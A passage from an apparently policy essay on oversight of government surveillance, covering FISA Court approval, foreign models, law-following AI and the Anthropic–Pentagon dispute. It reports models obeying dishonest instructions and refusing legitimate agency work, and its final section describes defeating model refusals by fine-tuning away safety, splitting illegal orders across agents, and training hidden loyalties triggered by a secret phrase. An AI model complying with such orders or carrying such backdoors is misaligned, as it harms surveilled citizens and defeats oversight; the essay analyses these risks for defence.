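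AI also makes the complaint that warrants cause delay less persuasive. A model that can read thousands of messages can help draft a warrant application in minutes. The government still needs probable cause, and a judge still needs time to read the application.

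## Requiring approval from a judge or from Congress

A judge who reads a surveillance application usually knows only what the government has put in it. Congress accepted that limitation when it created the FISA Court in 1978. The government must justify itself to the court before starting surveillance, but the court's worst failures have come from believing what the government told it.

### How the FISA Court decides

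According to Berman, in *Reimagining Surveillance Law*, the chief justice chooses the court's eleven judges from the ordinary federal trial courts, and they serve staggered seven-year terms. A president can neither assign a judge to the court nor remove one from it. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes how an application reaches them:

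1. An FBI agent sets out the facts in a request form, which supervisors and lawyers at the Bureau must approve.
2. A Justice Department lawyer turns the form into an application, and the agent confirms that it is accurate.
3. The FBI's director or deputy director certifies that a significant purpose of the surveillance is to obtain foreign intelligence, and that normal methods could not reasonably obtain it.
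4. The attorney general, or a senior official acting in that role, approves the application.
5. A judge decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and is using the phones, accounts or places that the government wants to watch.

An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the government can ask to renew it. FISA forbids the judge to treat an American as a foreign agent solely because of activities the First Amendment protects, a rule that would have ruled out many of Hoover's targets. In an emergency, the attorney general can start the surveillance first but must apply to the court within seven days.

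Normally only the government appears before the FISA court. Police also request ordinary search warrants without the suspect present, but a suspect who is later charged can usually challenge the warrant in open court, a chance FISA targets rarely get. The judge may appoint an outside lawyer as an amicus curiae ("friend of the court"), and must normally do so when an application raises a new or significant legal question. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven such appointments in 2024, when there were 352 applications.

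The court has refused a government request after hearing from an amicus, though appointing one does not guarantee a refusal. ODNI (2025) disclosed that in January 2025 the FBI had asked to use a classified surveillance technique. The judge appointed an amicus and then denied the request because the FBI had not shown probable cause that each facility it wanted to monitor was being used by a foreign power or its agent.

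### What the approval rates can show

Critics call the court a rubber stamp, and the older figures seem to support them, since it refused only 11 of about 34,000 applications from 1979 to 2012. Defenders usually reply that these figures count only final applications. The court's rules require the government to submit a draft at least seven days before the final application, and government lawyers often change or abandon the draft after the judge's staff ask questions.

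The figures for 2025 support that defense. According to the Department of Justice (2026), the court approved electronic surveillance in all 250 final applications that requested it and modified only eight of the orders, or 3 percent. The courts' own statistics start from draft applications and also include physical searches. Of 257 drafts, the court granted 157 without substantive changes, modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused three completely, so it changed or refused 39 percent.

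So the judges do read the applications, but the rate doesn't measure how much their changes mattered. A modification may shorten the surveillance or only add a reporting requirement. The count also understates the judges' scrutiny by leaving out cases in which the government answered a judge's doubts by adding facts to the application. In 2024, the court changed or refused 26 percent of the same types of application. The increase could mean that the judges became stricter or that the applications got worse.

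More seriously, an application that rests on a false statement counts as "granted" if the judge believes the statement.

The statistics also cover only surveillance that needs a judge's approval. In 2025 the FBI used national security letters, which demand certain business records without a court order, to get information about 1,962 Americans. The department reports only that the court's electronic surveillance orders targeted between zero and 499 Americans that year, and 1,962 is nearly four times the top of that range.

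### From one suspect to a whole program

Congress wrote FISA expecting judges to consider one suspect at a time. Since 2004 the government has also asked them to approve entire programs. One is the Section 702 program, whose rules a judge reviews each year. In 2024 that review took 30 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and the judge noted that the targeting rules were identical to those the court had approved the year before.

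A judge can weigh the evidence that one person is a spy much as they would weigh the evidence for any other warrant. But to approve a surveillance program, the judge has to predict whether a set of rules will pick the right people, which depends on engineering and on whether the staff will follow the rules. In *Statement of David Medine* (2014), the chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board told Congress that former FISA Court judges had been comfortable hearing only the government on individual requests, but thought opposing views would have helped them greatly with new programs.

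In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court began ordering certain phone companies to give the NSA nearly all their call records every day. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to an investigation. The government argued that everyone's records were relevant because investigators needed the whole collection to find a terrorist's contacts. The public could not have guessed this from the statute, and the court did not explain its reasoning in an opinion until August 2013, nearly three months after Edward Snowden's leak had exposed the program.

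According to the U.S. government's *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata under Section 215* (2013), fourteen judges had by then renewed the program 34 times. The renewals were weaker support for the government's interpretation than their number suggests, because the judges had all heard only the government's side and each new one could rely on the earlier rulings. The oversight board, with two members dissenting, concluded that the statute did not authorize the program. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In courts that heard both sides, a lower court upheld the program, but a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the statute did not allow it. Congress ended the program that year.

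The court allowed the program's analysts to search for a number only after one of 22 NSA officials had found reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. They could then look at the number's contacts, those people's contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 100 contacts, one approved search could reach about a million numbers.

In 2009 the government admitted that it had not met even this loose condition. An automated system had been comparing each day's records with a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, and NSA staff had checked only about 2,000 of those numbers for reasonable suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the safeguard had "never functioned effectively". For almost three years the judges had been renewing a program that did not work as the government had described it. The board later found no significant intentional misuse. That should worry anyone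 who has to approve an AI system, because it means an automated system broke the court's rules without anyone planning it.

Afterwards the court itself approved individual numbers for several months. In 2014 President Barack Obama revived the practice, requiring the NSA to get a judge's approval for each number except in emergencies, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recounted. A program can therefore have both types of approval, one for the collection and another for each search.

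### The Carter Page applications

The Carter Page case suggests that the former judges were too confident about individual requests. Page had advised Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and the FBI suspected him of working with Russia. The court approved four successive applications to monitor him. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found errors or omissions in all four, and WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI’s FISA Applications* reports that 17 were significant.

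Some of the worst errors in the applications were omissions. They didn't mention that Page had been an approved contact of the CIA for several years and had told it about some of the same Russians whose acquaintance made him look suspicious. Before the last application, an FBI lawyer altered an email so that it appeared to say Page had not been a CIA source, and later pleaded guilty to a crime for doing so. The Justice Department eventually treated at least some of the orders as invalid, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ watchdog finds ‘significant lapse’*.

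Rosemary Collyer, then the FISA court's presiding judge, called the FBI's conduct "antithetical to the heightened duty of candor" it owed a court that hears only the government's side. Her successor barred officials under disciplinary review over their FISA work from preparing further applications.

The inspector general then checked whether the Page case was unusual. Since 2001 the FBI has required agents to keep a "Woods file" of documents supporting every factual statement in an application. It adopted the rule after the court complained of errors in 75 applications. The auditors sampled 29 applications from 2015 to 2019. The FBI couldn't find the original file for four of them, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or statements without adequate support. The department reported 209 errors to the court, about seven per application, but considered only four of them material. Across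 more than 7,000 applications, at least 183 Woods files were missing or incomplete.

Officials replied that many of the errors were typos or other small mistakes, according to press reports collected by the Department of Justice. On these numbers, the sampled applications were far better than Page's. But a Woods file only shows whether the statements in an application have support. It would not reveal omissions, which did the most harm to Page, so the low number of material errors is weak evidence of how often agents left something out.

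*Searching for Accountability Under FISA* (Margulies, 2021) describes the problem as a paradox, because the court can improve the behavior of the FBI and the Justice Department only if they give it accurate information. Berman adds that when the court discovers a violation, it tends to let the surveillance continue while officials work out a remedy. That is understandable when a judge thinks the surveillance is preventing attacks, but it gives the agencies less reason to fear being caught.

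### The ruling withheld in 2026

The law also requires the government to publish the court's significant opinions, with secret details removed, within 180 days. The government met the deadline in 2025, when ODNI released that March's opinion on Section 702 on September 12. It missed the September 13 deadline for the opinion of March 17, 2026, in which the court objected to the agencies' filtering tools, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026).

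According to *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law* (Starks, 2026), Attorney General Todd Blanche had promised lawmakers that the government would meet the deadline. EPIC requested the ruling on October 7. ODNI agreed to handle the request quickly but did not answer two emails asking about progress, and EPIC sued on November 24. The ruling was still secret on November 28, according to *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026).

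The ruling could resolve a dispute about how bad the violations were. Senator Ron Wyden, who has read it, says the court found "major compliance problems". In a milder account from the administration's side, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), the proposed use of certain technical tools "could present deficiencies". Members of Congress have the classified text and can judge for themselves, but they can't quote it in a public debate about renewing the law. A speech in the Congressional Record (2026) cited press reports that the administration was appealing the ruling.

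Congress has tried to watch the court more directly. The 2024 surveillance law entitles certain members and staff to attend the court's proceedings. The Justice Department said it might admit no more than four observers at a time. Senators Grassley, a Republican, and Durbin, a Democrat, objected that the statute contained no such limit.

The publication deadline failed because nothing happened when the government missed it. Congress could make the court's approval of a program expire 30 days after a missed deadline, unless a judge finds that publication would cause specific harm. The agencies would then have a strong reason to finish the review on time.

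### What AI changes for the judge

AI could make the judge's dependence on the applicant worse if it drafts the applications. If the FBI gave a language model its past applications and told it to draft new ones that the court would approve, the model might learn to leave out whatever had made judges hesitate. No official would have to intend this, and the agent who signed the draft might not know that a fact was missing.

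By making applications easier to draft, AI could also overwhelm the court. The 257 proposed applications in 2025 came to about 23 for each judge. Twenty times as many would mean nearly two for each judge every working day, on top of their ordinary cases. The judges would probably start using AI to summarize the applications, and perhaps nobody would check either the AI-written applications or the summaries against the evidence.

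The speed of AI weakens FISA's emergency rule, which lets the government begin surveillance up to seven days before it applies to the court. That delay made sense when a week of surveillance produced a week of conversations, but an AI agent could read years of someone's email in minutes, map their network of friends and share the results across the government before a judge had heard of the case. FISA restricts the use of information from emergency surveillance that the court later refuses to approve, but officials can't forget what they have read. A better rule would let the agency collect the data and search it for the specific danger it had named, but forbid any other analysis until a judge had ruled.

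AI may also remove the need for help from an outside company that can insist on seeing a court order. When the FBI wants to tap a phone, it usually needs the phone company's help, and a company that helps without legal authority risks a lawsuit. This protection is imperfect, since phone companies helped with President Bush's warrantless surveillance program after 2001 and Congress gave them immunity in 2008. An AI agent searching records that the government already holds doesn't need a company's help. The judge's approval would then matter only if something else enforced the requirement, such as a database that blocks searches without it.

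AI would be most useful here for finding omissions. A model could read the whole case file, along with relevant records from other agencies, and list everything that counted against the application. It might well have caught the most important omission in the Page case, because the CIA had told the FBI about its relationship with Page before the first application. Margulies suggested in 2021 that machine learning could help evaluate draft requests. Such a tool would miss facts that nobody had written down, and it would raise false alarms, but with 257 applications a year lawyers could check every alarm. The judge should receive the model's full list, because if the FBI could edit it, the FBI would again control which facts the judge saw.

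### Approval in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain and the Netherlands both require a minister to approve the most intrusive surveillance and someone independent to agree before it starts.

| | United States | Britain | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves first | The attorney general | A minister | A minister |
| Who can refuse | One FISA Court judge | A judicial commissioner | A three-member board |
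| Technical expertise | Outside experts, if the court appoints them | A panel that advises the commissioners | One of the board's members |
| Who argues against the request | Sometimes an amicus | Normally nobody | Normally nobody |

Under the "double lock" in Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, a minister signs a warrant and then a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, reviews whether it is necessary and proportionate. In urgent cases the surveillance can start before this review, but the commissioner must rule within three working days. A warrant to read the messages of a member of Parliament normally also needs the prime minister's approval. That extra step makes it harder to spy on legislators, but it is a weak protection against a prime minister who wants to do it.

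The commissioners refuse very few warrants and, like the FISA Court, depend on the agencies seeking the warrants for their facts. In 2019 it emerged that MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had been breaking the rules on storing and deleting intercepted material for years. The commissioners had approved its warrants after receiving assurances that MI5 had reason to know were wrong. Requiring a second signature did not help much because both signatories relied on the same briefing. A British tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had acted unlawfully and that the Home Office had failed to make proper inquiries.

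The Dutch board, the TIB, began work in 2018. At least two of its three members must have been judges, and in practice the third is a technical expert who also votes. If the board finds a minister's permission unlawful, the permission lapses. In its first year it rejected roughly one request in twenty, which is a high rate for a body that sees requests only after a minister has approved them.

The Dutch agencies complained that the board slowed them down, particularly when foreign hackers switched servers and each switch needed a new approval. A temporary law that took effect in 2024 replaced some of the board's prior review in these cases with supervision by a different body, which can order a running operation to stop. The board's technical member, Bert Hubert, had resigned in 2022 over the plan for this law. The agencies' complaint was reasonable, because an approval for one server is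 useless once the hacker has left it. But the new supervisor has to notice a problem before it can stop an operation, and it has less time to do so when an AI agent is running the operation.

### A court that can check the facts

The most useful reform would be a permanent advocate to oppose the government in the FISA Court. The oversight board proposed in 2014 that the court call on special advocates from a panel of private lawyers, and the present amicus system resembles that proposal. But the judge decides which questions are new enough to need an amicus, and the Page applications looked routine. A permanent office could read every application. At the 2025 rate, that would be about five a week, which a dozen lawyers could probably handle. They would need access to the FBI's underlying file, since an advocate who sees only the application would know little more than the judge. They should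 also have the right to appeal when the court rules for the government, which an amicus lacks.

The court also needs its own technical staff. The oversight board noted that the judges could already appoint experts, and Margulies recommends a special master for technology. The Dutch go further and give the expert a vote. A permanent adviser without a vote would be easier to create in the United States, because the Constitution reserves the decision for judges. The adviser should be able to inspect a system directly instead of relying on the agency's description of it. Direct inspection might have revealed the NSA's automatic comparisons years before they came to light in 2009.

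When an agency wants to use AI for surveillance, the court should approve the system as well as the target. The application would have to state:

- which data the system can read, and from which agencies;
- whether it may only report to an official, or may also rank people, contact them or choose new targets;
- how often it wrongly flagged people in tests, including tests that the court's adviser designed;
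- which model and instructions the agency will use, with fresh approval for any important change.

The adviser could write fictional case files about lawful protesters and run them through the system. Before signing, the judge should know how many of the protesters the system recommended for investigation.

Deciding what counts as an important change is difficult. Companies update their models constantly, and a small change in instructions can alter what a system does more than a new model would. If every update needed a hearing, the agency would be running outdated software. The court could let its adviser clear minor updates within a day but require a judge's approval for anything that gave the system new data, new powers or a new purpose.

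### Authorization by Congress

A secret court allowed the collection of telephone records by interpreting an old statute. Some uses of AI are too dangerous to be authorized that way, and Congress could forbid them until it passes a law that specifically permits them. These might include systems that search the population for people to investigate, systems that infer political opinions, and AI agents that carry out covert operations inside the country.

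Congress has required its own approval for a surveillance system before. In 2002 the Pentagon was developing Total Information Awareness, a research program to find terrorists by searching for patterns in travel, financial and other records. In February 2003 Congress barred the government from using it on Americans without a specific law, and later that year it cut off most of the funding. In 2006 journalists reported that parts of the research had continued at the NSA under different names. A ban should therefore describe what a system does, so that an agency can't avoid it by renaming the system.

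Whether an AI system is legal or illegal by default matters because the president can veto laws. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot block executive decisions by a vote of one chamber and has to pass a law, which the president can veto. If the government may use an AI system until Congress forbids it, a president with the support of 34 senators can keep using it, but if the use is illegal until Congress permits it, the president needs a majority in both chambers.

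Expiry dates give Congress the same advantage later, because a president can't veto inaction. Section 215's approaching expiry in 2015 helped force the law that ended bulk collection of telephone records. But surveillance powers can remain in use long after they expire. Collection under Section 702 continued after the statute expired in June 2026, and companies that refuse to help risk large fines, as EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) explains. Section 215 expired in March 2020, but the government can still use it for certain investigations that began before then. An expiry date for an AI system should end the court's orders along with the statute, perhaps after a month in which the agency can finish urgent cases.

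Congress may approve a bad system. It has renewed surveillance powers many times, often just before a deadline and after warnings about terrorism. But requiring public authorization would at least have made members vote on whether the NSA could collect everyone's call records. Medine argued that the government should have made clear that it wanted Section 215 for this purpose when Congress renewed it in 2006. The law could state what a system may do and leave the technical details to a classified annex.

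### Delay, veto and rubber-stamping

The agencies' best argument against prior approval is that it takes too long. Some defensive uses of AI, such as blocking a cyberattack, require a thousand decisions an hour, more than a judge can review. For these it makes more sense to approve the system in advance and let it run within fixed limits. But few domestic investigations are so urgent that the government can't ask first, and FISA already provides for those that are. Agencies might accept prior approval more readily if the court had enough judges and staff to answer most requests within a day.

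Supporters of strong presidential power also object that an unelected judge should not have a veto over national security. Their case is strongest for intelligence gathering abroad, where courts have often deferred to presidents, and much weaker at home. The Supreme Court held in 1972 that the government needed a warrant for domestic security surveillance, partly because officials might otherwise use it against dissenters. A president whose request is refused can also return with better evidence or ask Congress for a new law. The judge can't start an investigation or choose its target, so the veto mostly protects people from government action.

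The objection that judges rubber-stamp surveillance applications is harder to dismiss. If a judge approves almost every application, the procedure may do little except make bad surveillance look respectable. But more refusals wouldn't prove that the court was working, because agencies might be submitting worse applications.

A direct test could measure how often the court notices that an application leaves out an important fact, which approval rates can't. Each year, with the presiding judge's agreement, an independent team could submit a few fictional applications with such omissions and reveal the deception as soon as the judge had ruled. Airport security uses similar tests to see how many hidden weapons its screeners miss. Congress would have to authorize the court tests, since lying to a court is normally a crime.

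## Building legal limits into the AI systems the government uses

A judge's refusal to approve an operation only matters if somebody obeys it. When people did the work, an agency that wanted to ignore a court had to find staff willing to break the law. Law-following AI is a proposal to keep that obstacle when software does the work, by designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions even if their users order them. The reforms of the 1970s offer no close precedent, because the tools of the time, such as wiretaps, worked whether or not their use was legal.

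### What a law-following agent would check

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of agent that both serve their user loyally. An "AI henchman" obeys the law only when breaking it would do its user too much harm, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. A law-following agent refuses an illegal order even if nobody would find out.

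The difference matters most in government, where users often face little legal risk. Legal immunities protect many officials from lawsuits, and a president can pardon people who commit federal crimes. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers. An AI henchman that weighed only the risk to its user would therefore rarely refuse an order from the White House.

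Older proposals assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues rely instead on language models' ability to read statutes and court rulings directly. Before acting, an agent would find the laws that apply, check whether they had changed, and reason about whether the action would break one. In a hard case it could consult a human lawyer.

They wouldn't require agents to obey every law, and they leave open exactly which ones should be covered. The Constitution, the main criminal laws and the basic rules on injuring other people matter far more than the rules on jaywalking. For intelligence work, the list should include at least FISA, the Privacy Act and the statutes that protect tax records.

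Many crimes depend on what the offender intended, and whether an AI agent can intend anything is controversial. O'Keefe and colleagues think the law could handle this in several ways, for example by asking what a court would infer if a person had done the same thing. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, an official may lawfully read one protester's public posts, and if the law treats reading everyone's posts the same way, a law-following agent will do that too.

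An agent of this kind can't protect people any better than the law does, and before 1976 the law was often weak.

| Order | Legal position at the time | Likely response of a law-following agent |
|---|---|---|
| CIA mail opening, 1953–73 | Officials knew it was a crime | Refuse |
| Burglaries under the Huston Plan, 1970 | Huston himself called burglary "clearly illegal" | Refuse |
| Name checks on Barry Goldwater's staff, 1964 | No statute clearly forbade them | Comply |
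| NSA watch list, 1967–73 | The NSA's general counsel saw no statute that limited it | Probably comply |
| Bulk collection of metadata, 2001–04 | FISA appeared to forbid some of it, but a Justice Department lawyer had approved it | Depends on whose reading of the law it had to accept |

### Legal doubt and the president's reading of the law

When an AI agent is unsure whether an action is legal, O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule than to rely on its own legal reasoning. An agent that relied on its own reasoning might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it across the whole government. Federal judges make a similar prediction when they have to apply a state's law and the state's highest court hasn't ruled on the point. The agent's prediction would have to leave out improper influences, so the agent couldn't count an action as legal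 because it could hide the evidence or expect a pardon.

This method works worst for secret surveillance. Many of the rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court, so an agent would have few rulings to base a prediction on.

An AI agent built to follow the law might also have to accept the president's interpretation of it, since those interpretations, usually issued through the Office of Legal Counsel, bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could require agents to reject such an interpretation, but don't answer. In 2004 James Comey followed Jack Goldsmith's advice that the president's interpretation bound him. An agent built to follow the same advice would have kept collecting metadata based on John Yoo's opinion, and it couldn't have threatened to resign, as Comey did.

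One compromise would be to let AI agents rely on the executive's own legal opinions for most business, but not for domestic surveillance or action against political opponents. For those, an agent would need a statute or court ruling that plainly allowed the action. Supporters of the unitary executive theory would object that Congress was making the president's staff disobey him. But FISA already makes unauthorized surveillance a crime, so the rule would add a way to enforce existing limits. Courts would still have to decide whether the rule was constitutional.

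Tying agents to the courts also risks concentrating power, because a single trial judge could change the behavior of every agent in the government with one ruling. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such cases to three judges chosen at random from around the country.

They also accept that an agent should sometimes act when an action might be illegal, since refusing at the slightest doubt would make it useless. The permitted level of doubt could depend on whether the action is reversible. An agency can later pay a grant that an agent wrongly delayed, but it can't undo officials' reading of a private message.

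### Who would answer for an illegal act

O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights. Nobody can jail an AI agent, and the proposal leaves open who would compensate the victim when an agent breaks a duty. In their example, a prison warden fabricates a note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but might have nobody to sue if the warden were an AI agent in a state with strong immunity from lawsuits.

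Congress could make developers or users liable for agents that aren't law-following, or let victims sue the federal government directly. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because violations may be hard to detect and government immunities weaken most lawsuits. So they would require an agent to reach a minimum score on a test of law-following before it could do sensitive government work. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) is a shorter version of the argument and includes the same demand.

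Even when an agent has been tested, the official who deploys it or changes its instructions should sign for it and answer for what it then does, as Hoover wanted John Mitchell to do for each burglary.

### What developers tell their models about seizing power

Some developers have already written rules on this subject. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values that Anthropic tries to train into its AI model, Claude. Like Davidson and colleagues, they warn that AI could replace the "many hands" that anyone seizing power illegitimately has always needed. They want Claude to refuse to help with such a power grab, as some soldiers and officials would have done, even if Anthropic asks.

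Claude is meant to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether someone gained that power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. This goes further than law-following AI, because Claude is supposed to support checks and balances even when no law requires them. A model that applied these tests might have refused to run the name checks on Goldwater's staff.

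But legitimacy is harder to judge than legality. As O'Keefe and colleagues point out, people largely agree on where to find the law, and courts can settle disputes about it, while ethics has no such procedure. An agent with its own views on legitimacy might refuse a lawful order from an elected president because a few employees of a private company had trained it to see the order as a power grab. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* raises the related problem that it is very unclear what Claude should do if the people giving it orders have no right to be in charge.

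Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers the company's general-access models and allows for specialized models that don't fully fit it. Anthropic sells a separate version, Claude Gov, to national security agencies, so the public can't assume that the same rules apply to it.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), lists "red-line principles", including a ban on mass surveillance. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI promises to uphold them "across all deployments of our models", which leaves no obvious exception for governments.

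In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI says it will not support government customers in mass domestic surveillance, retaliation against people for exercising their rights, or the use of AI to get around elections, audits or approval requirements. It also rules out letting an automated system decide that someone meets the legal standard for surveillance. These commitments concern which work the company will support, and training a model to refuse would be only one of several ways to enforce them.

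The definition of mass surveillance refers to "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and analysis, so it may not cover programs like the bulk collection of telephone records, which the FISA Court had both authorized and constrained. OpenAI expects its decisions in particular cases to build up like "case law", but the only sharing it promises is within the company, subject to legal and security obligations. The FISA Court's reading of Section 215 shows how far secret precedent can drift from the public's understanding of a rule.

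### Whether models refuse in practice

These documents show what developers want, but a trained model may behave differently. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues compared how people and language models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Llama, followed someone else's instructions when reporting dice rolls that earned money or declaring income for tax. When the instructions called for outright cheating, the models were much more likely than the people to comply. Telling a model specifically not to misreport reduced the cheating but usually didn't eliminate it.

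A tax game with small stakes is very different from spying on a senator, and developers have since replaced those models several times. Still, the comparison gives reason to doubt that a model will refuse whatever a decent clerk would refuse.

Models also refuse things they should do. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An official who meets many refusals like this will ask for a model that never refuses.

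A useful government test would therefore measure both errors. Testers could write pairs of orders that differed only in one legally important fact, such as whether a court had approved the search. They could also vary the rank of the person giving the order, or attach a confident but mistaken legal opinion. An agent that refused an illegal search for a junior analyst but performed it for the White House would fail where the safeguard was needed.

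Even a small failure rate matters, because people can repeat an order. If an agent obeyed an illegal order 1 percent of the time, and each attempt was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A human official would remember refusing the earlier requests. The agency therefore needs to record each refusal where every copy of the agent can read it, and to block the order until someone other than the requester has reviewed it.

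### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The biggest conflict so far over limits on government AI concerned the terms of a contract. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, the contract terms allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these two limits, because it couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

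In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI had changed surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off. He said it might instead compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic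 refused on February 26.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Formal designations followed in early March under two statutes that let the government exclude risky technology suppliers, and Anthropic received the notice on March 4. That same morning the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

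Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on March 9. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the federal appeals court in Washington refused on April 8 to suspend one of the designations while the case continued. The judges thought the financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of courts managing how the military got its AI during a war.

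On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it and had not given the company a proper chance to respond. The statute in her case concerns sabotage by an adversary, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect. Lin also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

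On September 25, the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The wording of the two laws helps explain the different results, because the one before the appeals court covers manipulation by any person, not only an adversary.

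On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, since it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In mid-November the case was still pending and the September ruling stood.

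The dispute with the Pentagon is weak evidence about law-following AI, because no model refused an order. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, so an AI agent that followed the law and nothing else would have met its demand. The two sides disagreed about whether existing law was strict enough and about who should decide.

### Who should set the limits

The government's supporters have a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, objects to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". If Anthropic may decide which lawful surveillance is acceptable, another company could decide that its model won't help enforce tax or labor laws. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call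 them for permission to make an exception. A commander would not want to depend on that call during an attack. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

An essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, questions whether a company should call its rules a constitution. A political constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, and no public gave Anthropic the authority to write one.

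On the other hand, refusing to sell something is different from governing. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the military could still do anything the law allowed without Claude. A power to compel the company would be more dangerous, because the government usually decides for itself what is lawful until a court rules otherwise, and in secret programs a court may not rule for years. A president who could force a company to remove a limit could use the AI without it throughout that time.

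Punishing a company for its objections also discourages others from raising theirs. In their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026), the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT asked to address the importance of Anthropic's public advocacy for limits on AI. Lin seems right that the government may take its business elsewhere but shouldn't try to ruin a company for turning the work down.

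The democratic argument supports limits set by elected institutions, which include Congress as well as the president. A statute against AI-driven mass surveillance would bind every supplier equally and leave no company executive with a veto. OpenAI also thinks that accountable democratic institutions, rather than "a small group of private actors", should answer these questions. Suppliers' contracts are a poor substitute for a statute, but until Congress acts, they are among the few limits available.

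### Ways around a refusal

A government that dislikes the limits on one company's model can buy another company's. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time the military cut its ties with Anthropic. Competition makes refusal less effective when the government needs only one supplier to agree. If five companies' models each independently had a 90 percent chance of refusing an illegal order, the chance that at least one would obey would still be 41 percent.

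The agency can also remove the limit on its own. It could take an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, and retrain it to comply. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety protection from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Developers have improved their defenses since then, but an agency that holds the whole model can retrain it in private for as long as it likes.

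Another method is to divide an illegal order into harmless parts. Suppose an official wants the tax authority to harass people who spoke at a rally. One agent could list the speakers from news reports, and another could match their names to addresses. A third could look for late filings in a batch of tax records that included theirs, and a fourth could draft routine audit letters. None of the four would have enough information to recognize political retaliation. People can be misled in the same way, as the telegraph companies were in Operation SHAMROCK.

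Hidden loyalties are the hardest to find. Someone who controls a model's training could make it behave lawfully except when a particular person uses it or when it receives a secret phrase. Davidson and colleagues treat this as one of the main routes to an AI-enabled coup. The hidden loyalty could be to a president, a company's chief executive or a foreign spy.

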